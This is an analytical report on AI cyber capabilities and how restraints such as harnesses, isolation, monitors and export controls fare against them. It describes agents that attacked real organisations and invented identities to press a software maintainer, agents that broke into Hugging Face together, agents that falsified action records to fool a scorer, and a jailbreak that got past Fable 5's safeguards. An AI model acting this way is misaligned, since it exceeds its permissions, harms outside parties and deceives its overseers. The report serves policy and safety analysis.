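Safe makers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists an expert with a given set of tools. A rating for a restraint would likewise have to specify the model it was tested against. Without such a rating, the claim that a strong harness restrains a powerful model risks becoming true by definition, because people can call any harness weak after it fails.

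The UK's AI Security Institute unintentionally compared models in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the providers' cyber filters. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused.

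| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to do this, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs only about one time in sixty. The true odds are less extreme because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. The lack of incidents among the other five models is weaker evidence, because a model that misbehaved as rarely as Sol would have more than a one-in-four chance of getting through 44 runs without an incident.

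None of these agents tried to break out of the institute's isolated machines. The test therefore shows what different models did with access they already had, and gives little evidence of how well they could have broken through a barrier. But the same internet access became unsafe as models improved, and AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

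A model's inclination matters as well as its ability. OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work with other agents. That may explain its large share of the attack better than any advantage in hacking skill, though the share also depends on how many agents ran each model. The chance that one agent gets out is

p = (chance that it tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries).

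More persistence raises the first term, and more skill raises the second. A restraint can work on either.

Running more agents also makes an escape more likely, just as repeated attempts make a model more likely to find a flaw. If each of 20,000 independent agents had a one in 10,000 chance of getting out, at least one would escape about 86 per cent of the time. In July, one agent's discovery helped all the others, which made matters worse than if they had been independent. METR believes that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run.

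A restraint is also more likely to fail when agents have more time and tokens. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them reason for longer. The isolation could therefore have passed a test with one agent and a small token budget, even though it would fail against thousands of agents running for days.

### Evidence that restraints can work

Defenders of the strong harness can fairly reply that OpenAI had removed many of its usual protections. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions OpenAI's customers use.

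That is a very large effect, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying rates. It also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Suppose the changes cut the share of agents attacking outside systems from one in ten to one in a thousand. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still attack. Instructions to stay within bounds also work mostly by making a model less inclined to cross them. They would do little to restrain a model whose operator wanted it to attack.

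OpenAI also reports that its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reached that conclusion with a later version of the monitors and after it knew what had happened.

An alert restrains agents only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were communicating, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

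Capable agents may also falsify the records that a monitor reads. METR found false records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All were in small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning would be harder to fool, as long as that reasoning remains honest.

The clearest measurement of one harness restraining many models comes from outside cyber security. *The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 146 questions of the kind that South Australian regulators handle, on subjects such as court procedure and mental-health crises. A good system would refuse some and answer the harmless ones.

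| Setup | Gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.9 points |
| Model that can look up documents | about 35 to 38 points |
| Model in the full harness | 21.9 points |

Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini refused 1.4 per cent. The full harness, which has about 3,000 lines of code, gives the model the restrictions that apply before each question, limits its sources to a register of 951 government entries, and requires it to state in a fixed format whether it is refusing. The harness reduced Opus's refusal rate on harmless, low-risk questions from 92.9 per cent to zero. All ten models refused more accurately with the harness, and a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored highest.

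Even with a narrower gap in refusal rates, the models often refused different questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair refused, both refused about 19 per cent on average without the harness and about 33 per cent with it. Two models with similar refusal rates could still treat the same person quite differently.

The harness also relied on risk labels that it would not have in ordinary use. The benchmark supplied a label with each question, and the harness turned these labels into restrictions. On the 103 questions that triggered no restriction, the models differed more in what they refused with the harness than without it. A working system would have to assess the risk itself, and its mistakes would weaken the restraint.

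Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the system around the model. Their results support this for a model that answers questions and has no reason to resist the harness, but do not show that a harness could contain an agent with tools and a goal that the rules obstruct. In the AI Security Institute's runs, different models behaved very differently in the same setting.

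Firms that use AI for cyber defence have some controls that depend less on how the model behaves. In discussions that the Bank of England summarised, they described restricting who may use the harness and for what, isolating its network, separating it from live systems, requiring approval for some steps and monitoring the work. They treated the model's own guardrails as only one part of the protection. An agent placed close to live systems can find their flaws earlier but can also do more damage there. The Bank's summary does not measure how well any of these controls work.

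Several such controls are safer than one, but only if they fail separately. If three controls each stop 90 per cent of escape attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same piece of software, one flaw in it could defeat all three. The break-in led OpenAI to recommend overlapping, independent controls, on the assumption that a model may attack the controls.

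### Whom a restraint binds

All these restraints depend on an operator who wants to limit what the agent does. They can prevent accidents and stop an employee or customer from misusing a harness that somebody else controls. A criminal who runs the harness can leave the restraints out. Criminals may still want some limits, for example to stop an agent from destroying data they hope to sell, but those limits would not protect the victim.

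A provider's safeguards reach further than the restraints in a harness because they apply to anyone who uses the provider's copy of the model. An attacker can write a harness without an approval step, but its requests to a hosted model still pass through the provider's computers, where the provider can filter them, watch for suspicious patterns and close the account.

| Who runs the agent | Restraints in the harness | Provider's filters and monitoring | Refusals trained into the model |
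|---|---|---|---|
| A company using a hosted model | As strong as the company makes them | Apply | Apply |
| An attacker using a hosted model | Absent | Apply, but the attacker may evade them | Apply, but the attacker may evade them |
| An attacker running an open-weight model | Absent | Absent | Last until somebody trains them away |
| A developer testing its own model | As strong as the developer makes them | Often switched off | Depend on the model |

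In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could watch the attackers use Claude, but they got much of the attack past the safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks. A provider that sees an attacker's requests may not recognize that together they form an attack.

Strict filters also get in the way of legitimate work. When METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts of the break-in, its cyber filters interfered until OpenAI gave the investigators access without them. Security testers and companies repairing their own software can have the same problem, so providers relax the safeguards for some trusted users.

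As a result, some of the most capable models run with the fewest safeguards. Both July incidents happened in tests where somebody had deliberately switched off the cyber filters. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, but it did not test this. When a developer evaluates a new model, safety may therefore depend almost entirely on isolation and monitoring, before anyone knows what the model can do.

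A provider's filters also matter less as open-weight models, which run without them, catch up. On 22 July, Epoch AI wrote that no open-weight model yet had the hacking ability seen in the Hugging Face attack. It cited estimates that placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. A month later, OpenAI expected open models to reach comparable ability soon. By October, anyone could download GLM-5.3-Flash, which did well in Booz Allen's intrusion test.

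When an attacker has such a model, the only remaining limits are the victim's defences. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems, and a human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the software project. Both defences would have worked the same way if a criminal had been running the agents.

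## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it. Such an order can achieve little if models are largely interchangeable, as Schneier has argued, but even a short restriction might be worthwhile if only a few models can do the most dangerous work.

### The order and its legal basis

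Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

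The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it does not say what harness it used or how many attempts each model needed. If the result is right, the Amazon report revealed no ability unique to Fable 5.

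The government may have worried more about what else a bypass could unlock. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter named military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

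Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence because of a risk from foreign military intelligence. The department often sends such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

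The main legal doubt is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic has not released the technology, because a user of Fable 5 never receives the model's parameters or source code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. The essay answers that the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it.

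Export law therefore applies more clearly to things people can copy, such as a model's parameters, than to hosted access, which a provider can switch off.

### Restoring access

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write in Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

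Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview when it shared the model through Project Glasswing in April. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Such programmes select people by what they intend to do, whereas the export order selected them by nationality. As written, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while denying Mythos 5 to a British company repairing its own software, though in practice it cut off both. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

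### The case against restricting models

Competitors can replace a restricted model. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, expected other frontier models to catch up within a few months and open ones within a year. Harnesses, which don't need a data centre, could shorten the wait further, and several are free. ASD listed five security harnesses in July:

| Harness | What it does | Open source, according to ASD? |
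|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MDASH | Runs over 100 agents that find, debate and prove flaws | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Defending Code Reference Harness | Scans code, checks findings and writes repairs | Yes |
| Cisco Foundry Security Spec | Adds Cisco's research notes and priorities to the work of agents running any model | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex security harness | Reviews code and checks repairs | Not stated |
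| Hadrian's OpenHack | Packages methods for finding flaws so that they run in ordinary coding harnesses | Yes |

Their makers present them as tools for defenders, but attackers can use them too, and ARTEX is also free.

Weaker models in such harnesses can match part of what Mythos Preview does, as GLM 5.1 did in IronCurtain. Rival frontier models also limit what a restriction on one company can achieve. Riegler and colleagues cite a test that the UK's AI Security Institute published about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level hacking tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent.

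Riegler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that restricting models is necessary, though not sufficient. A developer's test gives only a lower bound on what its model can do, because someone with a better harness may get more out of it. They acknowledge that this uncertainty is also the best argument for restriction. If a developer can't tell how much others will get out of a model, holding it back is a reasonable precaution.

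They are less persuaded by the argument that restrictions still stop typical attackers, who lack the skill to build a good harness. They reply that these policies target states and organised criminals, who have that skill, and that published harnesses soon reach everyone else. But the first part of this reply supports restriction, because if a state's hackers already have good harnesses, a better model may be the main thing they lack. TeamT5's observation that Chinese hackers badly want Western models fits this.

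### How long is the delay?

The case for restriction is strongest for tasks that only frontier models can do, such as writing full browser exploits. Mythos Preview far outperformed the other models at this in ExploitBench. An attacker who can't use a frontier model has to wait for an open-weight model to reach the same level.

| Estimate | Lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
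| AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI matches each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC attributing its figure to AISI's reporting, so that figure is not an independent estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a separate calculation based on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

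These figures suggest the longest delay that a restriction on closed models can achieve, though the delay could be longer after an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers of open-weight models can also choose to wait. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

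A better harness could shorten the wait. A rough comparison with two years of new models suggests that AISI's two weeks of work on a harness matched about six months of model progress, which is close to the whole lag. That estimate doesn't apply to writing browser exploits, where better harnesses helped much less.

Harnesses spread with almost no lag, as ARTEX did within months of its release. A developer can keep a harness secret, but others can build their own.

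### What defenders can do with the time

Suppose defenders repair a fifth of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. The length of the lag is then important, because 41 per cent of the flaws would be left after four months, the lowest recent estimate, and 21 per cent after seven months, the highest. After 18 days, the length of the June order, about 87 per cent would be left. If a suspension also takes the best model away from defenders, they will probably repair fewer flaws in that time. Vetted access avoids this problem because defenders can keep using the model while most attackers wait. It let Mozilla repair hundreds of Firefox bugs before the public could use a model of that class.

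Software fixes protect users only after they are installed. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users could get the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. A burst of fixes can therefore help attackers who have an open-weight model, unless the updates reach users very quickly. The NCSC now advises organisations to install updates within hours.

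Some systems can't meet that standard. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, they said slow patching is especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. A six-month delay does little for a machine that its owner updates once a year, though it may give the owner time to disconnect it from the internet.

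### Could governments control harnesses?

If harnesses add so much, governments might try to restrict them too, but US export rules would be a poor tool for this. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the rules exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption probably covers the open-source harnesses on ASD's list. A government could restrict a harness before it was published, but it would have to know that the harness existed. A working harness can be as short as 100 lines of code, and a programmer can have an AI model write much of it.

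A forbidden harness would also be hard to define. A ban on software that finds and tests flaws would cover the software Mozilla used to repair Firefox. A narrower rule could cover harnesses that contain working exploits, such as Incalmo. But professional testers use such exploits too, and the rule would miss a harness like ARTEMIS, which helps mainly by keeping a long attack organised.

Controlling a harness is more practical when a company runs it on its own computers. The company can check who its customers are and make them prove they own the systems they want to test. Providers of hosted models can also look for signs of known attack harnesses in the requests they receive. Neither measure affects someone who runs a free harness with an open-weight model.

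### Testing whole systems

Governments could instead consider harnesses when deciding which models to restrict. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 20 models, 10 harnesses and three token budgets make 600 combinations. A tester could run each new model in a simple harness and in the best public one, then repeat the second test when somebody publishes a better harness. The repeat is needed because a model that was safe to release in June might become dangerous in September with a better harness. Riegler and colleagues want open-weight models tested thoroughly before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

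Such tests also need a baseline. Anthropic and several Glasswing partners are drafting a severity scale for ways around a model's safeguards. It rates techniques by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. According to Riegler and colleagues, a technique scores zero under the draft if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a similar time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models met those conditions, the technique behind the June order would score zero.

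Counting successful bypasses would be a poor substitute. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge counted 40 per cent as successes. One of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. With GPT-4o, the judge counted 61 per cent as successes, and the researcher found usable harmful content in 46 per cent of all attempts. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders using a stricter method also rated GPT-4o's answers much more harmful than Sonnet 4's.

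It is unclear who would have to test a complete system. Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties fall on whoever develops a model or puts an AI system on the market or into service. A company that builds a harness for internal tests may do neither. The European Commission's guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third as much computation as the original training, and building a harness involves no training.

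Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever assembles the harness should have to assess the complete system, because that person controls it and can foresee what it will do. They would apply this duty to people who publish or rely on measurements of AI capability, such as evaluators and corporate buyers. They don't expect criminals to comply, which is one reason they still think restrictions on models are necessary.
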